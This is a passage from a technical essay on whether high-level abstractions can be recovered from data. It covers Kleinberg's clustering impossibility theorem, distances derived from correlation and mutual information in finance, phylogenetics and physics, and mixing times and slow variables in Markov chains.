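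Peixoto found a similar pattern in a network of political books, where links connect books that the same customers bought. The most probable single division had three groups, roughly liberal, neutral and conservative, but it belonged to a mode with only 13% of the total probability, while the largest mode had 23%. The four largest modes roughly combined the same five groups in different ways. One common method of forming a consensus took pieces from several modes and produced a division with very low probability.

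The five groups also depended on the model. The better-fitting model gave eight groups in its most probable mode, with subdivisions that did not quite match the earlier ones. Its other modes mostly rearranged the conservative books and were no longer simple combinations of shared pieces. The broad division into liberal, neutral and conservative books changed less between models than the smaller groups did.

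## Clustering: Kleinberg's theorem and the choice of metric

*Clustering* divides objects into groups using a distance between every pair of them, whereas community detection starts from a list of links. Clustering is therefore an obvious next step for someone who has constructed a distance and wants to get high-level objects from it. But there is no agreed rule for choosing the groups, and Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no rule can meet at once three conditions that each seem reasonable.

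### Three conditions that conflict

A *clustering function* takes the distances between two or more objects and returns a *partition*, a division in which every object belongs to exactly one group. The distances must be symmetric and positive but need not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose four boats, A, B, C and D, lie along a straight coast at 0, 1, 9 and 10 km, and the function returns the pairs {A, B} and {C, D}.

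- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the partition. Converting the kilometres to miles must leave the two pairs as they are.
- *Richness*: for every partition, there are some distances for which the function returns it. There are 15 ways to divide four boats into groups, including all together and all separate, and each must be the result for some set of distances.
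- *Consistency*: the partition stays the same if no distance within a group grows and no distance between groups shrinks. If A moves closer to B, and C and D sail further down the coast together, the function must still return the same pairs.

To see the conflict, suppose the function returns a single group for some arrangement in which the smallest distance is 1 km. By consistency, it must then return a single group whenever all distances are at most 1 km. Suppose it also returns the two pairs for some arrangement in which the boats in each pair are 1 km apart and the largest distance between the pairs is 8 km. It must then return the pairs whenever distances within them are at most 1 km and distances between them are at least 8 km.

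If the boats are now at 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 km, no distance exceeds 1 km, so the function returns a single group. Multiplying every distance by ten puts the boats at 0, 1, 9 and 10 km, where the function returns the two pairs. This change violates scale invariance, so a function that is both scale-invariant and consistent cannot return both partitions.

The same argument works for any partition and any *refinement* of it, meaning a partition that only splits its groups further. We make the small groups very tight, place them a moderate distance apart within each large group, and put the large groups very far from each other. Consistency then forces the coarse partition at one scale and the fine one at a larger scale. A scale-invariant and consistent function can therefore return only an *antichain* of partitions, a collection in which no member refines another. This rules out richness, which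 requires the function to return every partition, including the one with every object on its own, which refines all the others.

The impossibility remains for four or more objects even if richness excludes the two trivial partitions (all together and all separate), because {A, B}, {C}, {D} still refines {A, B}, {C, D}. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) points out that with only two objects, scale invariance and richness conflict even without consistency, because any distance between the objects is a multiple of any other. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) extends the impossibility to connected networks of at least three nodes, even if richness only covers partitions whose groups are each connected.

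### Any two of the three

Kleinberg also showed that for any two of the conditions, some version of a simple method called *single linkage* satisfies both. Single linkage starts with every object in its own group and links pairs of objects, closest first. Objects belong to the same group if a chain of links joins them. The versions differ only in when the linking stops.

| Stopping rule | Scale-invariant | Rich | Consistent |
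|---|---|---|---|
| When k groups remain | Yes | No | Yes |
| At a fixed distance, such as 5 km | No | Yes | Yes |
| At a fixed fraction of the largest distance, such as half | Yes | Yes, for three or more objects | No |

The method cannot return three groups if k = 2. If it instead uses a cut-off of 5 km, it links two boats that are 4 km apart but may separate them if all distances double.

The last version violates consistency in a less obvious way. Suppose three boats are each 10 km from the other two. The cut-off is 5 km, so each boat forms its own group. If the third boat sails away until it is 30 km from both others, the cut-off rises to 15 km and the first two boats merge, although the distance between them has not changed.

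### Changing what clustering has to deliver

In *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering*, Zadeh and Ben-David (2012) give the function the number of groups, k, along with the distances, and require only that it can return every partition into k groups. This removes the contradiction because no partition into k groups refines another. Single linkage meets the new conditions, but so does min-sum clustering, which minimizes the total distance between objects in the same group. The two methods can give different groups. Suppose six posts stand in a row 1 metre apart, and a seventh stands 1.5 metres beyond the sixth. For k = 2, single linkage puts the seventh post on its own, while min-sum clustering splits the row after the fourth post because that gives a total of 15 metres instead of 35.

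Zadeh and Ben-David add two more conditions, which leave single linkage as the only method that qualifies. The first is that the result depends only on the order of the distances. The second is that it depends only on the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the objects. They don't expect every good method to meet the second condition. It suits data such as folk tales that people have copied many times, where a chain of small changes connects versions with a common ancestor. For natural abstractions, a larger problem is that somebody has to supply k, the number of clusters, when the number of high-level objects is part of what one hopes to discover.

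Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, replace the clustering function with a score for each partition. Their version of consistency requires only that a partition's score doesn't get worse when points in the same group move closer together and the groups move farther apart. Another partition's score may still improve more and overtake it. One of their scores, the *weakest link*, takes the longest step that can't be avoided when moving from point to point within a group and divides it by the shortest distance between groups, so lower is better.

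Suppose twelve boats form six pairs along the coast, with 0.1 km between the boats in each pair and 1 km between neighbouring pairs. Treating each pair as a group scores 0.1, while joining neighbouring pairs into three groups of four scores 1. The pairs then move until the gaps between them alternate between 1 km and 100 km. Only distances between pairs have grown, so Kleinberg's consistency still requires six groups. The six groups still score 0.1, but the three groups now score 0.01. Ackerman and Ben-David use a similar case, in which six clusters turn into three, to argue that Kleinberg's condition is too strong.

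They are probably right about consistency, but their reply no longer yields a single partition. Always picking the partition with the best score gives a clustering function again. If the score is scale-invariant and every non-trivial partition can have the best score, that function must violate Kleinberg's consistency when there are four or more objects.

*Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) keeps the function but requires consistency only when the best number of groups stays the same. The best number is defined as the k at which going from k − 1 to k groups reduces the cost of the partition by the largest factor. For single linkage, the cost is the total length of the links. In the twelve-boat example, the best number is six before the move and three after it, so the condition allows the partition to change.

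Single linkage always satisfies this weaker condition. The *k-means* method chooses k centres to minimize the sum of squared distances from each object to its nearest centre. It does not always satisfy the condition, but it does when each object is more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own and no group is more than one and a half times the size of another. Under Kleinberg's original condition, k-means can fail however clear the groups are. If one group contracts into two dense halves, giving each half its own centre and merging two other groups may produce a smaller sum.

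### Returning groups within groups

The six pairs and the three larger groups are compatible if a method can return both. *Hierarchical clustering* does this by producing nested groups, from single objects up to the whole set.

Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, also record the distance at which groups merge. They impose three conditions: if the data contain only two objects, those objects merge at the distance between them; no objects merge below the smallest distance in the data; and shrinking distances never raises the distance at which two objects merge. Only single linkage satisfies all three. It merges two objects at the smallest r for which a chain of steps, each no longer than r, connects them.

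This method is stable, because changing every distance by at most 0.1 km changes every merger distance by at most 0.1 km. *Complete linkage*, which measures the distance between two groups as the largest distance between their members, is not stable. If three boats lie at 0, 1 and 2 km, the version that Carlsson and Mémoli study merges all of them at 1 km. If the last boat moves a metre further out, it joins the others at 2.001 km.

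Single linkage is stable but ignores density. It gives ten objects in a row, each 1 km from the next, the same hierarchy as ten objects that are all 1 km from each other. Many practitioners therefore prefer complete linkage or *average linkage*, which uses the average distance between two groups, even though both are unstable.

Whether single linkage is the only method that qualifies depends on the exact conditions. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, keep the nested groups but discard the merging distances, and stay closer to Kleinberg's conditions. Richness means that every partition can appear somewhere in the hierarchy, and consistency means that a partition that appears remains after a change that favours it. They also require that relabelling the objects doesn't affect the result. Infinitely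 many methods meet these conditions, and for some of them, a group produced by one method partly overlaps a group produced by another, so the two groups can't belong to the same hierarchy.

These methods still agree on groups that are clear enough. We can measure how clear a group is by dividing the largest distance between its members by the smallest distance from a member to an outsider. A lower ratio means a clearer group. For boats A and B in the original example, the ratio is 1/8. Kuroda and colleagues prove that each qualifying method returns every group whose ratio is below the method's threshold, which may depend on the group's size and the number of objects. All the methods in any finite collection therefore return every group whose ratio is below the lowest of their thresholds.

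This is the most encouraging result here for the idea that different learners find the same objects, but it has two limits. The thresholds can be arbitrarily strict, so for any non-trivial group, some qualifying method doesn't return it. For example, a method that requires a ratio below 1/10 would miss A and B. The theorem also assumes that all the methods receive the same distances.

### Choosing the units before clustering

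Scale invariance only guarantees the same clustering when all distances are multiplied by the same number. Changing the unit of one feature can change the order of the distances, and so can change the clustering.

Four points lie at the corners of a rectangle: (0,0), (2,0), (0,3) and (2,3). The horizontal sides have length 2 and the vertical sides have length 3. Single linkage with two groups links points along the shorter sides, so it groups them by height, putting (0,0) with (2,0) and (0,3) with (2,3). If someone records horizontal position in a unit half as long, the points become (0,0), (4,0), (0,3) and (4,3). The vertical sides are now shorter, so single linkage groups the same points by horizontal position.

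On a map, a metre east is as long as a metre north, so physical space determines how to compare the two axes. If the points are people, with hours of exercise per week on one axis and number of children on the other, nothing in the data determines how many hours should count as much as one child. The clustering groups people by number of children if an hour counts for less than 1.5 times its original weight, and by exercise if it counts for more.

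A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of its spread. In this example, that turns the rectangle into a square, so neither grouping is better. Rescaling makes the result independent of the original units, but it also assumes that a typical difference in one feature matters as much as a typical difference in another. The same choice arises for the activations of a neural network, whose coordinates an engineer can often rescale without changing what the network computes.

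### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe's *ugly duckling theorem* of 1969 shows that counting every property two objects share, without weighting any of them, makes any two distinguishable objects equally similar. It is named for the consequence that a duckling resembles a swan as much as one swan resembles another.

There are 2³ = 8 possible sets, including the empty set, of three birds: a swan on the left, a swan on the right and a grey duckling. If each set counts as a property that its members share, the two swans share "white", and the left-hand swan and the duckling share "grey or on the left". Any two birds agree on exactly four of the eight properties, because both belong to two of the sets (the set of just those two and the set of all three) and both are outside two others. Likewise, any two of n objects agree on half of the 2ⁿ properties.

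"Grey or on the left" seems artificial only because we already treat colour and position as basic. Someone whose basic terms were "white" and "grey or on the left" could define "on the left" as having both properties. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) presents a theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and "grue", a colour made up by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue.

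*Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) calls the conclusion about resemblance absurd and looks for an assumption to reject. The simplest one to reject is that all properties count equally. We could give "white" more weight because it helps predict other things about a bird, such as its species. But "white" has no advantage if all the things to be predicted also count equally. Both "white" and "grey or on the left" pick out two of the three birds, and the full list of properties treats all such pairs alike. The things to be predicted therefore need weights too. Wentworth's restriction to far-away variables is one way to supply them, but it works only if a distance is already defined.

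### Consequences for natural abstractions

Kleinberg's theorem rules out a function that meets all three conditions for every possible set of distances, but the natural abstractions hypothesis doesn't need such a function. The hypothesis concerns systems that actually occur, so it doesn't require every partition to be reachable. If new structure forms, as it did among the twelve boats, a good summary ought to change. People also use concepts at several levels, such as "tree" and "forest", and a hierarchy represents these better than a single partition.

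Whether to insist on scale invariance depends on where the distances come from. If a disease spreads only between people less than two metres apart, a cut-off at two metres has a physical meaning, so single linkage with a fixed distance is sensible. Constructed distances often have no such cut-off. For instance, a diffusion distance of 0.66 between two people in a network is neither near nor far in itself.

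The theorem also leaves open whether a particular set of data has stable groups. Take the points (0,0), (1,1), (10,10) and (11,11). The smallest distance between the lower two points and the upper two is nine times the distance within each pair, however much one stretches either axis. Single linkage therefore finds the same two groups in any units, which was not true of the rectangle. But stretching the axes is only one way to change a description. An observer who recorded only the difference between the coordinates would get zero for all four points and find no groups.

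## Building distance from correlation, and the problem of circularity

Many datasets record how variables change together but provide no distances for clustering. Researchers in finance, biology and physics therefore often convert correlation or mutual information into a distance, so that closely related variables are near each other and unrelated ones are far apart.

### Three formulas

Let ρ be the correlation between two variables X and Y. The simplest conversion is the log distance,

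d = −log|ρ|,

which is zero when ρ is 1 or −1 and infinite when ρ is zero. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models*, call it the information distance.

Studies of share prices often use

d = √(2(1 − ρ)).

*Collective behaviours in the stock market* (2014) derives this formula by treating each stock's returns as a vector, centred on zero and rescaled to length 1. The formula gives the straight-line distance between two such vectors, so it obeys the triangle inequality. Uncorrelated stocks are 1.41 apart and exact opposites are 2 apart, whereas the log distance between exact opposites is zero.

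*Complex systems* (2016) credits the formula to the physicist Rosario Mantegna. His preprint *Hierarchical Structure in Financial Markets* instead uses 1 − ρ² as the distance and reports that the triangle inequality held in every portfolio examined. The inequality doesn't hold in general. If A and C each have correlation 0.9 with B and 0.65 with each other, each is 0.19 from B, but they are 0.58 from each other, more than the sum of the other two distances, 0.38.

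*Variation of information* uses entropy H and mutual information I:

d = H(X) + H(Y) − 2I(X;Y).

This is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, plus the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. It is a true metric, as *A survey on Bayesian inference for Gaussian mixture model* (2021) notes. For the cold row of spins, where neighbours agree with probability 0.9, the formulas give:

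| Steps apart | Correlation | Log distance | √(2(1 − ρ)) | Variation of information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 2.23 | 1.34 | 1.98 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 4.46 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

All three formulas put the distances between spins in the same order, so a clustering method that uses only that order will find the same groups with any of them. But only the log distance is proportional to the number of steps between spins. With √(2(1 − ρ)), widely separated spins are all about 1.41 from each other. Four such spins form a nearly regular tetrahedron, so this formula doesn't show that the row is one-dimensional.

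Variation of information also depends on how much information each variable contains. Two ten-bit records that share nine bits are 2 bits apart, and so are two unrelated coin tosses. *Hierarchical Clustering Based on Mutual Information* describes relative versions that correct for this. One of them, 1 − I/max(H(X), H(Y)), gives 0.1 for the records and 1 for the coins. Continuous measurements add a difficulty, because their entropy grows without limit as the resolution becomes finer.

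### What is true by definition and what is not

If distance is defined as d = −log|ρ|, where ρ is the correlation, then |ρ| = e^(−d). Finding that correlation decays exponentially with this distance only restates the definition. The natural abstractions hypothesis has the same problem. If "far away" means "sharing little information", its claim that small summaries suffice at a distance is partly true by definition.

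However, this definition only covers pairs of variables, so it leaves open how much a large group of distant variables reveals together. In the broadcasting tree with two children per node and θ = 0.8, each leaf 20 levels down is at log distance 4.46 from the root, yet the sum of all the leaves has a correlation of 0.66 with the root.

The data also determine whether the distances match those between points on a line or in a plane. The formula gives a distance for each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 variables, whatever the data are like. Placing 100 points on a line takes only 99 numbers, and placing them in a plane takes 197, so if all 4,950 distances fit a line, we have learned something about the data.

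The smallest example is a chain A–B–C of variables with bell-curve (Gaussian) distributions. Suppose neighbours have correlation 0.5, and A and C are independent once B is known. Correlations then multiply along the chain, so A and C have correlation 0.25. The log distance is 0.69 between neighbours and 1.39 from A to C, so the distances add exactly before rounding. For Gaussian variables, this happens only if B separates A from C, as a Markov blanket does, or if the correlation between A and C has the same size as the product of the other two but the opposite sign. Checking whether log distances add can therefore help find Markov blankets.

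### A factor that every variable shares

Now suppose that a common factor Z supplies 30% of the variance of every variable, and the chain supplies the other 70%. The correlation becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 between neighbours and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475 between A and C. The log distance is now 0.43 between neighbours and 0.74 between A and C, so distances along the chain are no longer additive. Correlations stay above 0.3 however long the chain is, so no two variables can be more than 1.20 apart.

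Subtracting Z from every variable restores the original distances, but Z is the obvious candidate for a natural abstraction. The average of 1,000 neighbouring variables has a correlation of 0.997 with Z, so an analyst can estimate Z from either of two long stretches of variables, however far apart they are. An analyst who subtracts Z to recover the distances may then conclude that distant stretches share no information.

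One solution is to use the data without Z to decide which variables are far apart, and then return to the original data to see what those distant variables share. The analyst still has to decide which factors to remove. This is easy for a factor that affects every company in a stock market, but a factor that affects only the banks could be either a disturbance or part of the geometry.

Share prices show the effect on a large scale. *Complex systems* reports that distances between stocks shrink during crashes, because prices become strongly correlated.

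Not every shared quantity limits distance in this way. In the row of spins that may be hot or cold, the correlation at k steps is (0.8ᵏ + 0.4ᵏ)/2, which falls to zero as k grows. Temperature changes how often neighbours agree, but it doesn't push spins up or down, so it doesn't keep two distant spins correlated. Two long stretches still share one bit of information, because each reveals whether the row is hot or cold.

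### Unrelated pairs that are related as a group

Log distance can also break the triangle inequality. Let A and C be independent variables with equal variance, and let B = A + C. B has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them, so its log distance from each is 0.35, but A and C are infinitely far apart.

*Sequence alignment, mutual information, and dissimilarity measures for constructing phylogenies* (Penner, Grassberger and Paczuski, 2010) gives a similar example with DNA, using the logarithm of mutual information. Each DNA letter can be written as two bits. Sequence B is random, A is B with the first bit of every letter randomized, and C is B with the second bit randomized instead. A and C each share half their information with B and none with each other. Penner and colleagues think real evolution is unlikely to be so extreme, and note that building evolutionary trees does not require the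 triangle inequality.

Defining distance as the length of the shortest route through other variables forces the inequality to hold. A and C are then 0.69 apart in the first example, although knowing one gives no information about the other.

The *exclusive-or* is a harder case. Two fair coin tosses give two bits, and a third bit is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the three bits are independent, so all the log distances are infinite, but any two also determine the third. Wentworth's definition is based on what a variable reveals about all the far-away variables together, so the first coin is completely relevant to the other two bits, even though it is infinitely far from each.

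No formula based on pairs can detect this, because three unrelated coins would give the same distances. Checking triples helps, but 100 variables form 161,700 of them. A similar rule can also relate four or more variables in a way that no triple reveals.

### Evolutionary trees and hidden variables

Biologists have a good reason to expect log distances to add. DNA changes at random along each lineage, so two species' sequences become less alike as the branches between them get longer. The standard model, which *Phylogenies without Branch Bounds* (2008) describes, assumes that each site in the sequence evolves independently and that its next change depends only on its current state. With four possible letters per site, biologists replace correlation with determinants:

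d = −log [ |det J| / √(det D₁ det D₂) ].

J is a matrix of how often each pair of letters occurs at the same site in the two sequences. D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of each sequence's letter frequencies. For variables with only two values, this *log-det distance* equals −log|ρ|.

Distances can be represented exactly as path lengths on a tree if they meet the *four-point condition*. For any four species, compute

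d(A,B) + d(C,D), d(A,C) + d(B,D) and d(A,D) + d(B,C).

For the distances between four species to fit a tree, the species are split into two pairs in each of the three possible ways, the distances within the pairs are added, and the two largest sums must be equal. *Behind Every Great Tree is a Great (Phylogenetic) Network* (2017) credits this condition to Peter Buneman and adds that only one tree then fits the distances. Suppose A and B branch from one ancestor, C and D branch from another, and all five branches, including the one joining the ancestors, have length about 0.22. The sums are 0.89 for AB + CD, and 1.34 for both AC + BD and AD + BC. The smallest sum comes from pairing the species that share an immediate ancestor.

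The condition can expose a shared factor. Four consecutive variables in the Gaussian chain with Z give sums of 0.86, 1.38 and 1.49, so their distances don't fit any tree. But if we add the same 30% factor to the four species, the sums become 0.58, 0.84 and 0.84, which fit a tree. Distances can therefore pass the test even when a shared factor has distorted them.

Real measurements almost never meet the condition exactly, according to *A Stochastic Local Search algorithm for distance-based phylogeny reconstruction* (2010). Biologists can still recover the right tree if the errors are small. *Syntactic structures and the general Markov models* (2021) explains that neighbor joining, a common method that repeatedly pairs species, succeeds if no distance is wrong by more than half the length of the shortest branch.

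The best evidence that such methods work comes from an experiment in which the true history was known. Biologists bred a virus for hundreds of generations from a single stock and split off colonies at planned times. A colleague who didn't know the history then reconstructed it from the viruses' DNA using five methods. The estimated trees matched the real one well, and the reconstructed ancestral genomes were more than 98% accurate.

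Choi and colleagues extended the approach to data with no known ancestors. Their algorithm takes two observed variables, i and j, and compares d(i,k) − d(j,k) for every other variable k. If i and j are end points of the tree with the same parent, the difference is the same for every k. The algorithm then adds a hidden parent at a distance of

½[d(i,j) + d(i,k) − d(j,k)]

from i, and repeats the procedure with the parent in place of its children. For species A and B above, the differences are all zero, so the hidden ancestor is 0.22 from each.

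Given exact distances, the algorithm provably recovers the whole tree if the data come from a tree in which every hidden variable has at least three neighbours and no two neighbouring variables are independent or perfectly dependent. Hidden variables must also have the same number of possible values as the observed ones. Otherwise, a single hidden variable with 2ᵐ values could explain any pattern among m yes-or-no variables.

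With limited data, long distances are the least reliable. Given 1,000 samples, an estimate of a correlation near zero is typically off by about 0.03. A true correlation of 0.01 might appear as 0.04 or as zero, which would make the log distance 3.2 or infinite. The algorithm therefore ignores direct estimates of long distances and adds up short distances along the tree instead, so most long distances are calculated on the assumption that the tree is correct.

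Choi and colleagues applied these methods to the monthly returns of 84 large American companies. Many of the hidden variables corresponded to industries, such as one above Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile. In 16,242 newsgroup postings, they corresponded to topics such as sport, medicine and computing. Some words fit several topics. "Program", for example, occurs in discussions of both computers and space. A tree allows only one path between any two words, so it can't fully represent such overlaps.

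### Space from entanglement

Physicists have asked whether space could be recovered in this way. Parts of a quantum system can be *entangled*, meaning they are correlated in a way that no description of each part alone can capture. Cao, Carroll and Michalakis (2016), in *Space from Hilbert Space*, start with a quantum state divided into parts that have no locations. They compute the mutual information between each pair of parts, convert it into a length with a decreasing function such as −log, and define the distance between two parts as the length of the shortest route between them. They then use *multidimensional scaling* to look for coordinates that reproduce these distances and to determine how many dimensions are needed.

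Cao and colleagues tested this on two systems whose geometry they already knew. For a chain of 100 quantum spins, one dimension accounted for 98% of the structure, as measured by the technique's eigenvalues. For this chain, they used squared correlations from a known formula because the mutual information was hard to compute. For the two-dimensional *toric code*, two dimensions stood out but accounted for only 59%, partly because −log was not the ideal function for that system.

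The right function depends on how quickly mutual information decays with distance. Leighton-Trudel (2025), in *Emergent Distance from Mutual Information in the Critical 1D XXZ Spin Chain*, proposes 1/√I, which is proportional to ordinary distance r if mutual information falls as 1/r². In the cold row of spins, where mutual information falls exponentially, this formula gives about 11 for ten steps and 102 for twenty. This breaks the triangle inequality, because 102 is more than the two ten-step distances combined. An analyst who tries several functions until one gives the expected geometry has built that geometry into the result.

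The method also needs a state in which the entropy of any group of parts is half the total mutual information between parts inside the group and parts outside it. Relations like the exclusive-or don't meet this condition, because any two of their variables have no mutual information. The toric code has a similar problem when divided into single spins, since neighbouring spins are uncorrelated. Cao and colleagues recovered its geometry only after grouping the spins into larger regions.

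Defining distance by correlation also requires a division of the system into parts. *Locality from the Spectrum* (2017) argues that a quantum system's possible energies usually determine a division into locally interacting parts, if one exists. *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?* (2024) disputes this, arguing that any method based on the energies alone would give infinitely many divisions. Choosing a division is the quantum version of choosing whether to describe two particles by their positions or by their centre of mass and separation.

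*How are Entanglement Entropies Related to Entropy Bounds?* (2024) raises a more basic form of circularity. In ordinary space, things have to be next to each other to interact. No amount of entanglement lets two systems exchange signals, and creating entanglement takes local interactions. Deriving nearness from entanglement therefore seems backwards, since creating entanglement already requires nearness. As a compromise, the paper suggests starting with a list of which parts are adjacent and using entanglement only to set the distances between them. For a social network, this would mean taking the friendships as given and using correlations to set the distance between each pair of friends.

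Cao and colleagues accept that they still have to show their distance is the one physicists normally use, which will require studying how the states change over time.

### Evidence from outside the correlations

Testing a distance on new data guards against patterns that arose by chance. Choi and colleagues fitted several models to half of the newsgroup postings and tested them on the other half. A model with one hidden variable that could take many values fitted the first half best, but the best trees with hidden topics did better on the second half. Those trees also beat a tree that linked the words directly, by about 0.7 bits per posting.

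But a shared factor will usually appear in both halves, so this test can't distinguish a common cause from a short distance. Predicting the correlation of a left-out pair is a stricter test. In the chain with the shared factor, adding the distances from A to B and from B to C predicts a correlation of 0.42 between A and C, but the true value is 0.475.

*Interventions* can separate influence from common causes. Two oil companies' shares may move together because both depend on the price of oil. If a fire closes one company's refinery and the other's shares hardly react, the companies have little direct influence on each other. But nobody can rerun evolution or set share prices at will. Wentworth's definition also requires relevance, which is not quite the same as influence. Moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather, but its reading helps predict a storm. A distance based only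 on interventions would put the barometer infinitely far from the storm.

The strongest check is agreement with a distance built from other information. *A sharp bound on spacetime distance from quantum entanglement* (2026) does this mathematically for a class of models in which geometry has its own definition. It proves a minimum distance that grows without limit as mutual information vanishes, so weak correlation implies large distance in these models without being used to define it.

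Mantegna grouped the stocks of 443 companies using only their daily prices between 1989 and 1995, then compared the groups with the industries listed by Forbes magazine. With few exceptions, each group contained companies from a single industry. Chevron, Texaco and Exxon, for example, were close together. The comparison doesn't depend much on the formula for distance, because Mantegna linked the stocks with a minimum spanning tree, which uses only the order of the distances.

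Where the two classifications differed, the prices may have been more informative. Forbes grouped gold, aluminium and copper companies together as nonferrous metals. In the price data, the gold miners were the group furthest from the rest, while the aluminium and copper companies were close to the paper producers. Mantegna's explanation is that gold miners depend mainly on the price of gold, which has little effect on the other companies.

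## Separation in time, text and agent records

A record of a changing system already comes in order, whereas an analyst who starts from correlations has to construct a distance. Successive snapshots form nested blankets, so the Telephone Theorem applies to them directly. But clock time alone doesn't show how far apart two moments are in Wentworth's sense. Ordinary air loses the details of its molecules' motion in a fraction of a microsecond, while a footprint on the Moon can last for millions of years.

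### How quickly a system forgets

When a system's successive states form a Markov chain, its *transition matrix* P lists the probability of every move from one state to the next. If the chain can get from any state to any other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period, the probabilities of its states approach a fixed distribution π, wherever it started. Pal and Mesikepp (2025), in *Finite Markov Chains and Monte-Carlo Methods*, define the mixing time as the smallest number of steps n for which every starting state x satisfies

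½ Σ_y |Pⁿ(x,y) − π(y)| ≤ ε.

Here Pⁿ(x,y) is the probability of going from state x to state y in n steps, and ε is a tolerance the analyst chooses.

The eigenvalues of P determine how fast this happens. Each eigenvalue λ has a pattern across the states, called a *mode*, that each step multiplies by λ. One eigenvalue is always 1. If λ* is the largest absolute value among the others, the *spectral gap* is 1 − λ* and the *relaxation time* is 1/(1 − λ*).

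A two-state chain that switches with probability 0.01 at each step has a second eigenvalue of 1 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.98. The correlation between its states n steps apart is therefore 0.98ⁿ, which is 0.13 after 100 steps. The spectral gap is 0.02 and the relaxation time is 50 steps. With a tolerance of 0.01, the mixing time is 194 steps. The row of spins, read from left to right, has a second eigenvalue of 0.8 and a relaxation time of 5 steps.

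In larger chains the exact mixing time is hard to compute, but the relaxation time t_rel limits it:

(t_rel − 1) ln(1/2ε) ≤ t_mix ≤ t_rel ln(1/(ε π_min)),

where π_min is the smallest probability in π. For the two-state chain, this gives a range of 192 to 265 steps. The bounds apply to *reversible* chains, whose statistics are the same forwards and backwards. *Spectral gap of nonreversible Markov chains* (2023) defines a relaxation time for other chains and proves similar bounds.

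Some systems mix slowly because they get stuck in one group of states. A cold magnet can keep most of its spins pointing up for a very long time, even when pointing down would have lower energy, because the states in between have higher energy. *Exploring Metastability in Ising models* (2025) relates the mixing time and spectral gap of such magnets to the height of this energy barrier.

### The horizon decides what counts

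A conserved quantity has an eigenvalue of 1 and never decays, while a slow mode has an eigenvalue just below 1 and decays last. For example, an office is built of either brick or wood, with equal probability. Each minute, the heating switches on or off with probability 0.01, and the door opens or shuts with probability 0.1. The table shows how many bits of information each feature's present state provides about its later state.

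| Minutes later | Brick or wood | Heating | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.013 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

A good summary for predicting the next minute includes all three features. A summary for predicting 20 minutes ahead can leave out the door, and one for 1,000 minutes ahead needs only the building material. Over several centuries even the material may change, since the building may burn down or be replaced. "Conserved" therefore often means only that a quantity changes slowly compared with the prediction horizon. Taking the limit in the Telephone Theorem would discard the heating, although anyone deciding whether to bring a coat this afternoon needs to know about it.

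A quantity that changes constantly can also stay correlated with its past values. If a lamp switches between red and green every minute without fail, its present colour determines its colour at every later minute. The lamp's mode has an eigenvalue of −1, so the correlation changes sign at each step but never shrinks.

### Finding slow variables in data

The office example starts with a list of features, but an analyst often has only a long recording and must find the slow variables in it. One method is a *Markov state model*, which chemists use to study simulated proteins. They divide a protein's possible shapes into many small states, count how often the protein moves between them over a fixed interval called the *lag*, and compute the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix.

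Suppose a molecule has four shapes, A1, A2, B1 and B2. At each step it changes its number with probability 0.3 and its letter with probability 0.01, but never both at once. The eigenvalues are 1, 0.98, 0.40 and 0.38. The slow mode, with eigenvalue 0.98, is positive on both A shapes and negative on both B shapes, so the analyst groups the shapes by letter. After five steps, the slow mode still has 90% of its strength, while the two faster modes have about 1% or less. The letter alone follows exactly the two-state chain above.

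The analyst can test a grouping by changing the lag. An eigenvalue λ measured at a lag of n steps gives an implied timescale of −n/ln λ, which should be the same at every lag if the grouped states still form a Markov chain. Grouping by letter gives 49.5 steps at any lag. Putting A1 in one group and the other three shapes in another gives 1.9 steps at a lag of one and 7.7 at a lag of ten, because this grouping mixes fast changes with slow ones.

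*Slow feature analysis* looks for a function of the measurements that changes as little as possible from one moment to the next, without dividing the data into states. To rule out a constant function, it requires an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The mean squared change is then 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between successive values, so the slowest function is also the easiest to predict from its previous value. For the molecule, the mean squared change is 0.04 for the letter and 1.2 for the number. The method can then look for the slowest function uncorrelated with the first.

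However, a feature that changes slowly isn't necessarily relevant. Dust on a camera lens may change more slowly than anything in the room being filmed. The dust affects later pictures from that camera, but not the room itself. An observer with a different camera would see the same furniture but different dust.

### Information between distant characters

Word order also gives a text a natural measure of distance. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, measured how much information one character provides about another as the number of characters between them grows. This information fell roughly as a power of the separation in English, French, a Bach partita and a human chromosome. Much of the long-range information seemed to come from poems in the French sample and from web markup in the Wikipedia sample.

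Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the same quantity in a large collection of web pages. It fell steeply over the first 5 to 10 characters, then slowly, as about d^(−0.12), at long distances d of up to thousands of characters. At that rate, increasing the distance tenfold removes only 24% of the information. The information was lower in Wikipedia articles and appeared to drop faster beyond about 1,000 characters.

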